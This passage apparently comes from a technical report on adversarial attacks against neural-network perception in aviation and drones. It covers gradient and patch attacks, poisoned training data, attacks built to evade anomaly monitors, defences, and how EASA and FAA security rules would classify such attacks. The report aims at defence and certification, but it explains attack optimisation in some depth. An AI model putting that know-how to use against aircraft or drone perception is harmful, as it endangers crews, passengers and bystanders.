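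Funding problems add to the delays caused by approval. RNTF says US policy requires the Department of Transportation to pay for GPS improvements that benefit civil users, but the White House budget office has regularly blocked the money because GPS is a military system. Critics see anti-jam antennas as the clearest case of avoidable delay, because RNTF considers them low-risk and highly effective. The United States has eased its export controls on some of these antennas, but civil aviation still lacks a standard for them.

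## Adversarial images against learned landing and traffic-detection models

A camera could guide an aircraft to a runway when GPS is jammed or the ILS is out of service, but an attacker may be able to mislead the neural network that interprets the camera's images.

*Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026), a paper on work done at Airbus, describes a typical landing system. A network finds the four corners of the runway in the image. A conventional program then calculates the camera's position from the corners' places in the image and their real coordinates.

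Small errors in locating a runway's corners can cause large errors in estimated position. From 3 nautical miles, a runway 45 metres wide spans about 31 pixels in an image that is 4,000 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees. If the network places each edge one pixel too far out, the runway appears 33 pixels wide, and an estimate based on width alone puts it about 340 metres too close.

### Computing the most harmful change

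The attacker looks for the small change to an image that most increases the network's error. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, write the problem as

maximise f(x + δ) − f(x), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

where x is the image, δ is the change, ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel, and f is the network's output, such as a steering command. To push the output the other way, the attacker minimises the same expression.

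In the simplest case the output is a weighted sum of the pixels, Σ wᵢxᵢ, so changing each pixel by δᵢ changes the output by Σ wᵢδᵢ. The attacker does best by raising every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowering every pixel with a negative weight by ε, so that every change increases the output. Suppose the image has 100,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, every weight has a size of 0.001, and ε is 0.01. Each pixel change adds 0.00001 to the output, and together they add 1.0.

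Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so their typical combined effect grows only with the square root of the number of pixels. Here it is 0.00001 × √100,000, or about 0.003. The aligned change has 316 times the effect, although a person might notice neither. A network can therefore work well despite ordinary camera noise and still fail against a deliberate change.

For very small changes, a real network behaves roughly like a weighted sum. The attacker calculates the gradient, which gives the effect of each pixel on the output, and moves every pixel a little in the harmful direction. The attacker then brings any pixel that has gone beyond the limit back to it, and repeats the process. Researchers described such changes for image classifiers in 2014. *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019) applied the idea to a network that steers a car, and one altered image changed the predicted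 steering angle from −4.25 to −2.25.

An attack that calculates the gradient requires a copy of the network and is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker works without a copy and can either submit images and observe the outputs, or design the change on a similar network and hope it also works on the target.

### Designing a pattern for many views

Unlike a change to individual pixels, a patch has to work through the camera, from different distances and angles and in different light. The attacker therefore optimises one pattern p over many simulated views:

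maximise the average error of f((1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ T(p))

Here T resizes, tilts and relights the pattern, M is a mask that is 1 where the pattern covers the image and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. At each step, the attacker's software picks a batch of background images and random views, calculates how the pattern's colours affect the average error, and adjusts the colours slightly. The resulting pattern is usually weaker in any one view than a pattern made for that view alone, but it works in more views.

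*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) describes methods that also change the brightness at random or blur the pattern. Size is a particular difficulty for aircraft, because a pattern that works when it fills a quarter of the image may do nothing when it covers a few pixels. *The Vanishing-Truth Patch* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore optimises a single patch over a continuous range of sizes. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a study of road scenes, adds padding around its training images so that people and patches take up less of the picture, as they would in an image from a high-resolution camera. It also penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels to make the pattern smoother.

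*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) tested patches against a network that finds vehicles in overhead images. Adding simulated weather when optimising the patches did not improve them and may have weakened them. In digital tests with weather, the patches still cut the network's average precision, a standard detection score, from 34% to between 6% and 14%.

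### Checking collision-avoidance networks

Before researchers studied landing cameras, they tried to prove that a simpler aviation network behaved correctly. ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, stored its advice for each situation in a table of more than 2 GB, which was a lot for certified aircraft computers. A set of 45 small neural networks could replace the table and take up less than 3 MB. Earlier tests had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but tests can't cover every possible input to a network.

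*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a program that searches for an input that makes a neural network break a stated rule. Each network tested had 300 units that output either their input or zero, whichever is larger. A unit's behaviour is linear once the program knows whether it is on or off, but trying every combination would mean checking 2³⁰⁰ cases. Reluplex instead starts without deciding which units are on, adjusts their values until they are consistent with the network's calculations, and splits the problem into two cases only when repeated adjustments fail. The search ends with either an input that breaks the rule or proof that the rule holds for the whole range of inputs.

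The program proved that 42 networks never report "clear of conflict" in specified encounters with another aircraft directly ahead. For a rule about distant, slower aircraft, it proved 41 networks correct in about 110 hours total and ran out of time on four. It also found a network that broke a rule about which turns it could advise when the other aircraft was far above or below. The proofs had a small gap because the program used rounded arithmetic and could not fully rule out that rounding had affected a result.

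These networks take five measurements, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and the proofs don't check whether those measurements are true. A false aircraft created by radio would still produce valid inputs. The method is also much harder to use on images. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that the on-or-off choices make the number of cases grow exponentially. *Conv-Reluplex* (November 2026) extended the approach to convolutional networks, the type commonly used for images.

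### TaxiNet and the closed loop

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing neural network that helps keep an aircraft on the centreline while taxiing. It uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading relative to the line, and a simple controller steers using these estimates. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the line, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

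Steering the aircraft changes the next camera image, so researchers have to test the network, controller and aircraft together. A single adversarial image may have little effect. If it puts an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second 3 degrees off course for one second, the aircraft moves 26 cm sideways before the controller uses the next image to correct it. Repeated errors in the same direction are dangerous because these deviations add up.

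Julian and colleagues searched for such a series in a flight simulator, using their own small version of the network. They reduced each image to 128 grey values, partly to make attacks harder. In the linear case above, the advantage of an aligned change over a random one is the square root of the number of inputs, so this reduction lowers it from 316 to about 11. Without interference, the aircraft was on average 29 cm from the centre after 20 seconds. The search could alter each value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by up to a fixed limit. It found no way to make the aircraft leave the taxiway with a limit of 0.027, but succeeded after 26 steps with a limit of 0.028 and after 11 steps with 0.040.

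The threshold is approximate, because a better search might succeed below 0.027. The attack also altered the 128 values directly. An attacker without that access would have to change the brightness of large areas of the scene in time with the aircraft's movement.

A painted marking caused a similar failure by accident. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, worked backwards from the runway's edge to find every starting position from which a simulated TaxiNet aircraft would leave the runway. From one group of positions, the network mistook a side marking for the centreline, and the aircraft steered towards it and ran off the runway. When the researchers covered the marking with a patch of runway colour, the aircraft taxied safely. It also taxied safely at night, when the marking was too dark to cause the error.

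This is the best evidence that a fixed pattern on the ground can steer an aircraft off its path. Random testing needed 145 simulations on average to find one such failure. But the marking misled the network only from certain positions, so an attacker would need to know where the aircraft would be, or design a pattern that worked from more positions.

With road vehicles too, an attack can fool a network without changing what the vehicle does. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a study in which existing attacks on object detectors failed to affect the driving system as a whole because their designers had not sufficiently considered the vehicle's physical behaviour.

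### Attacks on landing models

In *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection*, Li, Angelov and colleagues (2024) applied seven digital attacks to networks that estimate an aircraft's position and angles from runway images. Several earlier networks became much less accurate. The attacks changed pixels directly and the team tested still images, so the results don't show whether an aircraft would have missed the runway.

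Theau and Ducoffe looked for natural conditions that would cause the largest error. They rotated 100 runway images, as if the aircraft were banking, and changed the contrast. Their system's typical error was already about 200 metres on a larger set of unaltered images. With up to 10 degrees of rotation and a moderate change in contrast, their best search, which treated the network as a black box, raised the typical error above 1,000 metres within two seconds of computing per image. The usual gradient method reached only about 500 metres and did worse than random guessing in some tests, because it got stuck on changes that were harmful but not the worst.

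The 1,000-metre figure needs to be interpreted with care because the researchers counted a missed runway as a 5,000-metre error, although a system that reports no runway is safer than one that reports a false position. A real aircraft also measures its bank angle with inertial sensors and could rotate the image back before the network processes it. More generally, the study shows that a network that withstands gradient attacks may still fail under ordinary conditions.

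*Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues, 2023) proposes a closed-loop test that automatically searches for landings that break safety requirements, using a simulated Beechcraft Baron. The search does not include an attacker, but a similar test could show whether an adversarial patch affects the landing or only some of the images.

Attackers could also tamper with a network before anyone installs it. In a Trojan attack, they alter its training so that it works normally until a chosen trigger appears. *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing* (2025) examines this threat for drones. The attack requires access to the training data or the network, but the trigger can be much simpler than an optimised patch.

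There seems to be no published test of a printed or projected pattern against a model that lands an aeroplane on a runway.

### Traffic detectors

Camera-based traffic detection has received even less attention from attackers. *AVOIDDS* (2023) provides images of other aircraft and a simulator that tests whether a detector helps prevent collisions, so researchers could use it to measure how an attack changes the flight path. No such attack appears to have been published. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026) lists patches that hide aircraft as a threat to air taxis, but most of the published evidence comes from other tasks.

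*CBA* (2023) describes patterned ground that hides aircraft parked on it from detection by overhead cameras, even though the cameras have a clear view of both the aircraft and the pattern. *Adversarial Attacks Against AI-Powered Object Detection* (2026) reports severe weaknesses in a detector meant for low-altitude security. Neither paper shows that a patch could hide an approaching aircraft from another aircraft in flight.

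Distance makes such an attack much harder. In the camera described above, a light aircraft with an 11-metre wingspan is only 23 pixels wide at one nautical mile, and a one-metre patch on it is two pixels wide. The patch would have little detail left to mislead the network. It could work at closer range, but by then the aircraft carrying the camera might have little time to avoid a collision. The attacker would also need to put the pattern on the aircraft they want to hide, and would risk losing that aircraft in the collision.

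### A pattern beside the runway

If an attacker paints a 10-metre square on the ground near the runway, it appears 0.1 degrees wide, or about 7 pixels, from 3 nautical miles away. On a normal 3-degree approach, the camera sees the ground at such a shallow angle that the square appears about 19 times shorter than it is wide.

| Distance from the pattern | Width in pixels | Height in pixels | Time away at 136 knots |
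|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nautical miles | 7 | 0.4 | 79 seconds |
| 1 nautical mile | 21 | 1.1 | 26 seconds |
| 500 metres | 76 | 4 | 7 seconds |

To look square from the approach, a flat pattern would have to be about 190 metres long, which would be hard to hide from airport staff. An upright panel would not be foreshortened, but airports restrict obstacles near runways. Many networks also shrink the image before processing it. Reducing 4,000 pixels to 1,000 would leave the pattern less than 2 pixels wide at 3 nautical miles.

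A patch near the runway would therefore have most of its effect in the last seconds of the approach. It would influence fewer images, but the crew or autopilot would have less time to recover. Taxiing aircraft are easier targets, because a one-metre pattern 20 metres from the same camera spans about 190 pixels. The consequences are usually less serious at taxiing speed, though.

Most physical experiments took place at much shorter distances than those in a landing. The 2022 survey describes patterned clothing tested at 4 to 10 metres and a projector placed 1.5 metres from its target.

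Projecting an adversarial pattern onto a surface leaves no mark, but daylight can wash the pattern out. *Optical Adversarial Attack* (2021) reports that a projected pattern changed a network's output only when its designers accounted for background light and how the surface reflects light. *Transient Adversarial 3D Projection Attacks on Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024) found that its attack weakened quickly in bright conditions and suggests using it below 400 lux, near sunset or sunrise or on overcast days. Direct sunlight can reach 100,000 lux. Projection onto a runway would be more feasible at night, though the pattern would still have to cover a large area.

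Shining light into the camera avoids the need to illuminate a large surface. *DoubleStar* (2021) describes an attack on drones that judge distance with two cameras. Such a drone finds the same object in both images and calculates its distance as

Z = F·B/s

where F is the focal length, B is the gap between the cameras and s is how far the object shifts between the images. Two light sources produced spots that the software wrongly matched as one object. The large apparent shift made the object seem very close, and a commercial DJI drone detected an obstacle half a metre away in daylight although nothing was there.

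### Drones at close range

The clearest cases of adversarial patterns changing a real flight path involve small drones. These drones fly slowly and close to people, and some depend on a single camera.

*Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues, 2023) proposed mounting a patch on one drone to control another, and tested the idea on a collection of images. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues, 2023) tested it in flight, using patches on an attacking drone to lure away a second drone that was supposed to follow a person. Mounting the patches on a drone let the attacker keep them in the victim's view.

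*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) attacked drones that follow a person by keeping that person the same size in the image. A neural network draws a box around the person, and if the box shrinks, the drone flies closer, as it would if the person were moving away. The researchers covered an umbrella with a printed pattern that made the network draw the box too small.

If the box is r times its proper size, the drone settles at r times its intended distance. A box half the proper size would bring it from 12 metres to 6. As the drone approaches, the umbrella looks larger and the camera sees it from a different angle, so Xie and colleagues optimised the pattern to work throughout the approach.

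They succeeded in every closed-loop trial with their own drone when they had full knowledge of the network, drawing it close enough to catch, crash or otherwise attack. They also tested the umbrella on a DJI Mini 4 Pro, a DJI NEO and a HoverAir X1 without access to the drones' internal software. All three came closer, and the team demonstrated captures and crashes. These tests are much stronger evidence than digital attacks because the pattern passed through a real camera and the drone responded. But the target was usually within 20 metres and the attacker held the pattern in view, and an attacker couldn't do that with an airliner on approach.

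The main results for aircraft come from images, simulators and researchers' own flights, so they don't show how often anyone attempts such attacks on aircraft in service.

| Study | Target | Attacker's knowledge | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and colleagues | Taxiing network | Full | Closed-loop simulator | Left the taxiway with pixel changes of 0.028 |
| Li and colleagues | Runway detector | Usually full for these attacks | Still images | Larger position and angle errors; flight path not tested |
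| Theau and Ducoffe | Landing position | Outputs only for the best search | Still images | Typical error above 1,000 m; flight path not tested |
| Xie and colleagues | Their own person-following drone | Full | Real flights | 100% success; drone came within reach |
| Xie and colleagues | Three commercial drones | No internal access | Real flights | All came closer; some captured or crashed |
| *DoubleStar* | Drone obstacle avoidance | Based on how stereo cameras match images | Real drone | False obstacle at 0.5 m |

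### Adversarial training and filters

The most direct defence is to include attacks in the network's training. At each step, the developer finds a harmful change to a training image and adjusts the network to give the right answer anyway. In mathematical terms, the developer chooses the network's weights θ to

minimise the average of max L(θ, x + δ)

where L is the error and the maximum is over all the changes δ allowed to the attacker.

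Li and colleagues trained their runway detector this way. Its average error rose under attack from 19.5% to 21.4% on synthetic images and from 26.3% to 29.0% on real landing images. These small increases are encouraging, but the team used the same attack methods in training and testing, so the results don't show how the detector would perform against a new method or a physical patch. An error of 26% on unaltered real images is also far too large for landing.

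It is better to test a defence against an attacker who has studied it. *ARMOR* (2026) tests detectors of cars in aerial images against both patches designed without knowledge of the defence and patches optimised directly on the defended network. Such tests should also include bad weather and camera noise, because *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) found that patches do more damage when combined with natural noise.

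*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) describes adversarial training as too computationally demanding for small drones. But training normally takes place on the ground, so the developer's computers should handle most of the extra computation. The drone would need a more powerful onboard computer only if the hardened network were larger.

The same survey describes filters that need less computation and that blur or compress each image before the network processes it. They remove the fine detail that many digital attacks depend on, but an attacker can design a smooth pattern that survives blurring. Strong blurring would also make a distant runway harder to find.

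### What formal guarantees cover

Formal verification can prove that no image change within a stated limit will cause a wrong answer. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) checked a prototype Airbus network against three common types of image change. It sped up the calculation by relying on the steadily increasing effect of these changes, but larger networks and sharper images remained difficult. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) extends such checks to changes in the camera's viewpoint, using a runway classifier as its example.

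The guarantee covers only the changes that its designers specified. A guarantee that allows every pixel to change by up to 0.01 doesn't cover a patch that changes a few hundred pixels from black to white. The security rules determine whether certification has to consider patches.

Some methods offer guarantees against patches in particular. PatchCleanser, which Ghazanfari and colleagues list among the defences, covers different parts of the image in turn and compares the network's predictions. If one cover hides the whole patch, the prediction should change and reveal the attack. *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2025) reports that, in a drone simulator, a detector with provable protection reduced the success rate of attacks designed against it. Both approaches need a limit on the patch's size. If the runway is distant, a cover large enough to hide the patch might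 also hide the runway.

Theau and Ducoffe suggest combining a fast search with a slower proof. Their search discarded more than 80% of the possible rotations within ten rounds, so a formal checker could cover only the rest. The discarded rotations are safe only if the error changes smoothly as the image rotates. That assumption fails if the network suddenly switches from the runway to another object, which a patch might cause.

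### Monitors and independent sensors

A monitor tries to detect bad outputs during the flight. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a landing network to estimate the uncertainty in its prediction of each point on the runway. *LARD 2.0* (2026) describes how their system uses these estimates in a consistency check based on RAIM in satellite receivers.

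The check has a limitation similar to RAIM's. Four runway corners provide eight image coordinates, and the system must solve for six unknowns, three for position and three for the aircraft's angles, which leaves two independent checks. A patch that shifts one detected corner would probably fail them, but if it shifts all four to where they would appear from another position, the system finds no inconsistency. Taking the three angles from inertial sensors would leave five checks, and detecting more points on the runway would add others. The network's own uncertainty estimate is weaker protection, because it was calibrated on ordinary images and an attacker can try to make the network confidently wrong.

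Researchers have already designed attacks to evade monitors. In *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Khazraei, Meng and Pajic (2023) altered both the camera images and the other sensor data of a simulated drone landing on a moving vehicle. The altered images and data agreed closely enough that the drone's anomaly detector raised no alarm. This attack requires far more access than placing a patch. Xie and colleagues needed only the umbrella. They designed it to change the box smoothly and in step with the scene, so that checks for sudden jumps would not detect the attack.

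Research on cars suggests that the timing of an attack also matters. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) reports that a simulated driver and the car's safety features stopped all random and standard gradient attacks. An attack timed for the most dangerous moments still succeeded 82.6% of the time.

Independent sensors are harder to fool with the same pattern. As with GNSS spoofing, an inertial system would reveal a sudden jump in the camera's position estimate but could miss a slow drift. Inertial drift of 2 nautical miles an hour can add about 20 metres of error in 20 seconds, so the camera's estimate could shift by nearly half the width of a 45-metre runway in that time without clearly conflicting with the inertial position.

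A second camera-based method is a less independent check on a landing camera than the ILS, GNSS or radio altimeter, which don't depend on the camera and can each expose a false position caused by a patch. Nemcovsky, Yaakoby and colleagues showed in *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems* that patches can also increase the error of software that tracks a vehicle's motion from images. But a landing camera is most useful when GNSS or the ILS is unavailable. If an attacker jammed GNSS near a runway without an ILS, only the inertial system and the altimeters would be left to reveal the error.

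## How aviation security rules treat learned components

The certification rules' definition of an attack determines whether a manufacturer has to defend a landing camera against a pattern painted beside the runway. The rules for large aeroplanes cover "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction" and were written mostly with networks, software and data links in mind.

In Europe, the requirement is CS 25.1319, which EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 25* added in 2020. A manufacturer must show that it has identified and assessed the security risks to the aeroplane's equipment, systems and networks, and reduced them "as necessary", but it may choose its own protections. The rule covers only attacks that could affect safety, so it excludes a flaw in the device that takes passengers' card payments. It applies to new applications for approval, not to designs already approved.

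### The process, step by step

Most manufacturers show compliance by following a standard that has two numbers, ED-202A in Europe and DO-326A in the United States. EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) accepts it as one possible way to comply. To see how the standard works, suppose airline engineers use a laptop to load software into a computer that guides the aircraft.

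1. The manufacturer draws a security perimeter around what it has to protect and lists every connection that crosses it, including the laptop's. It also records its assumptions about the outside world, for example that the airline controls who can use the laptop.
2. It lists the assets inside the perimeter, such as the guidance software, and the harmful results of an attack on each one. Here the result would be false guidance near the ground.
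3. It works out threat scenarios, which are the routes an attacker could take. Someone might steal the laptop, alter a software file and wait for an engineer to load it.
4. It rates the severity of the result on the scale that safety engineers use for ordinary failures, which runs up to "catastrophic".
5. It rates the level of threat, meaning how feasible the attack is with the existing protections in place.
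6. It decides whether that combination of severity and threat is acceptable. If not, it adds a protection, such as a digital signature that the computer checks before accepting new software, and rates the threat again.
7. It verifies that the protections work, through analysis, reviews and robustness tests. Where necessary, testers also take the part of an attacker.
8. It writes instructions for keeping the protections effective in service, such as how to manage the signature keys.

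The security process differs from ordinary safety analysis mainly in step 5, which considers how hard an attack is rather than how often a failure will happen. A corrupted file that would arise by chance once in a billion flights could appear on the next flight if someone creates it on purpose.

The acceptable level of risk depends on the type of aircraft. For example, EASA says a "major" safety effect might be unacceptable on a large aeroplane but acceptable on a large helicopter.

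Of the two companion standards, ED-203A (DO-356A) gives methods for assessing risks, and ED-204 (DO-355) covers security after the aircraft enters service. The revised edition of ED-204 also covers ground equipment. According to an extract in the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, protections can include non-technical measures such as operating procedures.

In October 2024, EUROCAE's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024), or ED-202B, replaced ED-202A, the 2014 version of the main standard. It explains the process better and adds a questionnaire for judging how a design change affects security. EASA's guidance still names ED-202A, so a manufacturer that wants to use ED-202B needs EASA to accept it as an alternative.

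### The FAA's unfinished rule

The United States has no general rule like CS 25.1319. Since the Boeing 787 programme, the FAA has instead imposed "special conditions", binding requirements written for one design. They generally require the manufacturer to isolate or protect the aircraft's systems from unauthorised access, prevent harmful changes to them, and set up procedures to maintain the protection. The FAA accepts DO-326A and its companions as a way of meeting these conditions.

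An advisory group of industry and government experts unanimously recommended a general rule in 2016. The FAA proposed one in August 2024, in *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024). The new section, also numbered 25.1319, would apply to large aeroplanes, and matching rules would cover engines and propellers.

The proposal has not become law. The FAA had not sent a final version to the White House budget office by 1 June 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026). That same day, the FAA published special conditions for a Honeywell modification to the Boeing 757. In July, GAO still described the rule as proposed. The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents*, updated on 15 September, lists one recent final rule, on cockpit voice recorders.

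The FAA published a separate proposal in June 2026 to write frequently used special conditions into its standards. However, the changes described in *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* (Ryan, 2026) concern matters such as cabin layouts, emergency exits and thrust-reverser controls.

The delay probably makes little difference to the protection of a new airliner, because the 2024 rule would mostly repeat what the special conditions already require. The FAA issued 68 special conditions from 2013 to 2022, each taking about 170 hours of staff time, and expected the rule to save the agency only about $92,000 a year. It also wanted the rule to make requirements more consistent from one project to the next.

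The delay could matter more for a learned component. The FAA writes these special conditions when a design has new connections that its ordinary rules don't address. A camera and neural network with no link to an outside network might not prompt a special condition, but a general rule would still apply to them.

Security duties continue after certification. An airline must run a network security programme if special conditions require it to take action. The programme includes controlling access to the aircraft's systems and responding to incidents. The FAA can also order changes to aircraft already in service. In February 2026 it required locks on network interfaces in certain Bombardier aeroplanes, according to the National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026).

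### Four attacks tested against the definition

The 2024 proposal takes its definition of an intentional unauthorised electronic interaction from RTCA's glossary. It is a "circumstance or event with the potential to affect the aircraft" that results from human action, through "unauthorized access, use, disclosure, denial, disruption, modification, or destruction" of information or of the interfaces to aircraft systems. The definition covers malware and "the effects of external systems", but not "physical attacks such as electromagnetic jamming".

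The original ED-202 wording, quoted by GlobalSpec, excludes "physical attacks or electromagnetic jamming", while the FAA's proposal uses both "or" and "such as". The choice could affect what the exclusion covers. "Such as" makes jamming a kind of physical attack, so "physical" must include attacks from a distance, whereas with "or" it might mean only hands-on damage.

GNSS jamming is outside the definition, even though it denies the aircraft information. Ordinary safety rules still apply, and the aircraft has to cope with losing GNSS as it would if a receiver failed.

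**GNSS spoofing** probably falls within the definition, because the counterfeit signals come from an external system and carry false information. The scope of RTCA's *Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations* (2014), an edition that is no longer active, includes the consequences of "forged data". The FAA's proposal also lists GPS "digital data" as a possible source of vulnerability. Replay is less clear, because the data is genuine. Spoofing often follows jamming, so the definition could cover only the later part of an episode.

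Official usage is also inconsistent about whether spoofing counts as a cyberattack. GAO wrote in a July 2026 audit that there had been no reports of successful cyberattacks on avionics. Spoofing had by then affected many thousands of flights, and the same audit lists spoofed GPS positions among the possible results of cybersecurity incidents.

Poisoned training data fits the wording of the definition if someone alters the data without permission, because that is an unauthorised modification of information that could affect the aircraft. But CS 25.1319 protects the aeroplane's equipment, systems and networks, and the attacker may have altered images on a contractor's server years before the aircraft flew. The trained network eventually reaches the aircraft as software, which is a good reason to include the attack. However, a signature check on that software would not reveal the poisoning,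 because the developer would have signed the network without knowing about it. It is also unclear what "unauthorised" means if the attacker posts misleading images on a public website and the developer collects them.

A pattern painted beside the runway is the hardest case to classify. It is deliberate and could affect the aircraft, but nothing electronic passes between the attacker and the camera, so on the most natural reading it falls outside the definition. Whether it is also a "physical attack" depends on the wording above. The FAA's examples of physical security problems include contaminated fuel and cut wires, which require access to the aircraft, while a person painting the ground never touches it.

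This boundary would be odd, because an attacker who cast a pattern with a digital projector might be making an electronic interaction, while one who painted the same pattern would not, even if both had exactly the same effect on the network. A painted pattern is also more like GNSS spoofing than like a cut wire, because the pattern and the spoofed signal both give false information to a sensor that is working properly.

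Even if security rules don't cover the pattern, the manufacturer still has to show that the system is safe in normal use. Normal use should include confusing markings, since an ordinary side marking was enough to steer a simulated TaxiNet aircraft off the runway. But a safety analysis may reasonably give little weight to markings that almost never occur by chance, which are the kind an attacker would choose.

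### Part-IS and the training pipeline

CS 25.1319 applies to a product. Europe's other main security rule, Part-IS, applies to organisations. It consists of two regulations:

- Regulation 2022/1645 has applied to organisations that design and build aircraft, and to airports, since 16 October 2025.
- Regulation 2023/203 has applied to airlines, maintenance companies, air traffic control providers and aviation authorities, among others, since 22 February 2026.

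Each organisation needs a management system for finding and reducing the information security risks that could affect aviation safety. EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-IS.AR Issue 1, Amendment 1* (2025), guidance for authorities, describes a process that starts from safety risks and then considers how threats could exploit weaknesses in "information assets". EASA's *AMC & GM to the Articles of Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1645* gives "attack path" the same meaning as ED-202 does, so the results of an assessment under one document should be usable under the other.

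This approach works much better against poisoned data than a rule about the finished aircraft. If a network helps land an airliner, its training images, their labels, the training computers and the file containing the finished network are all information assets that could affect safety. The manufacturer should know who can change them, keep a record of changes, and be able to rebuild the network from a trusted copy.

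Many of these assets may belong to someone else. One company might supply the images, another might label them, and the developer might start from a network that a university released. Part-IS requires an organisation to consider the risks from its links with others, but a labelling company or a university may have no aviation approval of its own. The manufacturer then has to secure their work through contracts and checks.

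Those checks have limits. Suppose an attacker has altered 100 of 100,000 training images. If n is the number of images that inspectors choose at random, the chance that they pick at least one altered image is about

1 − 0.999ⁿ

For 500 images this is 39%, and inspectors would need to examine about 3,000 to reach 95%. They would also have to recognise the alteration. A digital fingerprint taken when the camera records an image would reveal any later change to it, but not a false label or a misleading object already in the scene.

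Part-IS offers less protection against a pattern painted on the grass beside a runway. An airport has to manage risks to its information systems, which don't include the grass. The manufacturer might have to protect the design of the network, since a stolen copy would make it easier to optimise a pattern, but an attacker could still work with a similar network.

### What machine-learning guidance adds

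EASA's 2020 security guidance has no separate provisions for machine learning. The agency covered the subject in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. In it, EASA asks applicants to identify the security risks that machine learning introduces, including risks to the data sets, then document how they will reduce those risks and verify that the protections work. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

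These requests follow the order of the ED-202A process and explicitly include data sets in the assessment. They don't set a minimum level of resistance for a network.

SAE, an American standards body, and EUROCAE have worked on a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing machine-learning products. It mainly covers sound development, but good records of where data came from would also make poisoning harder.

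### A landing aid in the certification process

Suppose a manufacturer wants to add a landing camera to a large airliner. A neural network locates the runway's corners in the camera's images, and the autopilot steers using the aircraft position calculated from them while the pilots monitor it.

The security perimeter is easy to draw around the equipment: the camera, the computer, the stored runway coordinates and the link to the autopilot are inside it, and the software-loading port crosses it. The first open question is whether the camera's view also counts as a connection across the perimeter. If it doesn't, the manufacturer may never list a pattern painted to mislead the camera as a threat scenario.

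Severity is easier to judge, because safety engineers already assess it for every other landing system. A false position might have a minor effect if the system only displays guidance and the pilots can see the runway. The effect could be catastrophic if the autopilot follows that position close to the ground and the crew has no other guidance.

| Threat scenario | What existing rules settle | What they leave open |
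|---|---|---|
| Someone loads altered software | In scope; access controls and signatures are established protections | Little |
| Someone alters the runway coordinates | In scope; the manufacturer can protect the data and check it | Little |
| Someone spoofs the GNSS position used to check the camera | Probably in scope | Whether replay counts, and how much the check may rely on GNSS |
| Someone poisons the training images | Part-IS covers the organisation; the attack is probably in scope for the aircraft too | How much evidence shows that the data and network are clean |
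| Someone paints a pattern beside the runway | Safety analysis should cover naturally confusing markings | Whether it is in scope, how to rate the threat, and what counts as passing a test |

Even if the manufacturer includes the pattern, it will struggle to rate the threat. Paint is cheap, but the attacker needs access to ground near the runway and enough knowledge of the network to design the pattern. One assessor could reasonably rate the attack as very difficult because there seems to be no published test of it on a landing system, while another could rate it as fairly easy because similar attacks work on small drones.

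For protection, the system could compare the camera's position estimate with inertial and radio-altimeter data, or refuse to guide the autopilot when no independent source is available. Airport staff could also look for strange markings during runway inspections. Because the manufacturer doesn't control those inspections, it would have to record them as an assumption and ask airlines to confirm it for each airport.

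Verification is harder still, because even if a network resists 1,000 test patterns, a better search might find one that defeats it. By comparison, a tester can establish fairly clearly whether a computer rejects software with an invalid signature. EASA's guidance rightly calls for testing from an attacker's point of view where necessary, but it doesn't specify how much the tester should know about the network, how large the patterns should be or how long the search should last.

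Retraining the network, even just to make it work better in haze, can change its response to every image, including patterns that it used to resist, so the developer should reconsider its resistance each time. The questionnaire in ED-202B could help engineers decide which tests to repeat, though repeating all the pattern tests would be safest. The manufacturer must also assess threats that it did not foresee, so if researchers published a successful attack on a similar network, it would have to consider whether its own aircraft were vulnerable.

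### More guidance or new objectives?

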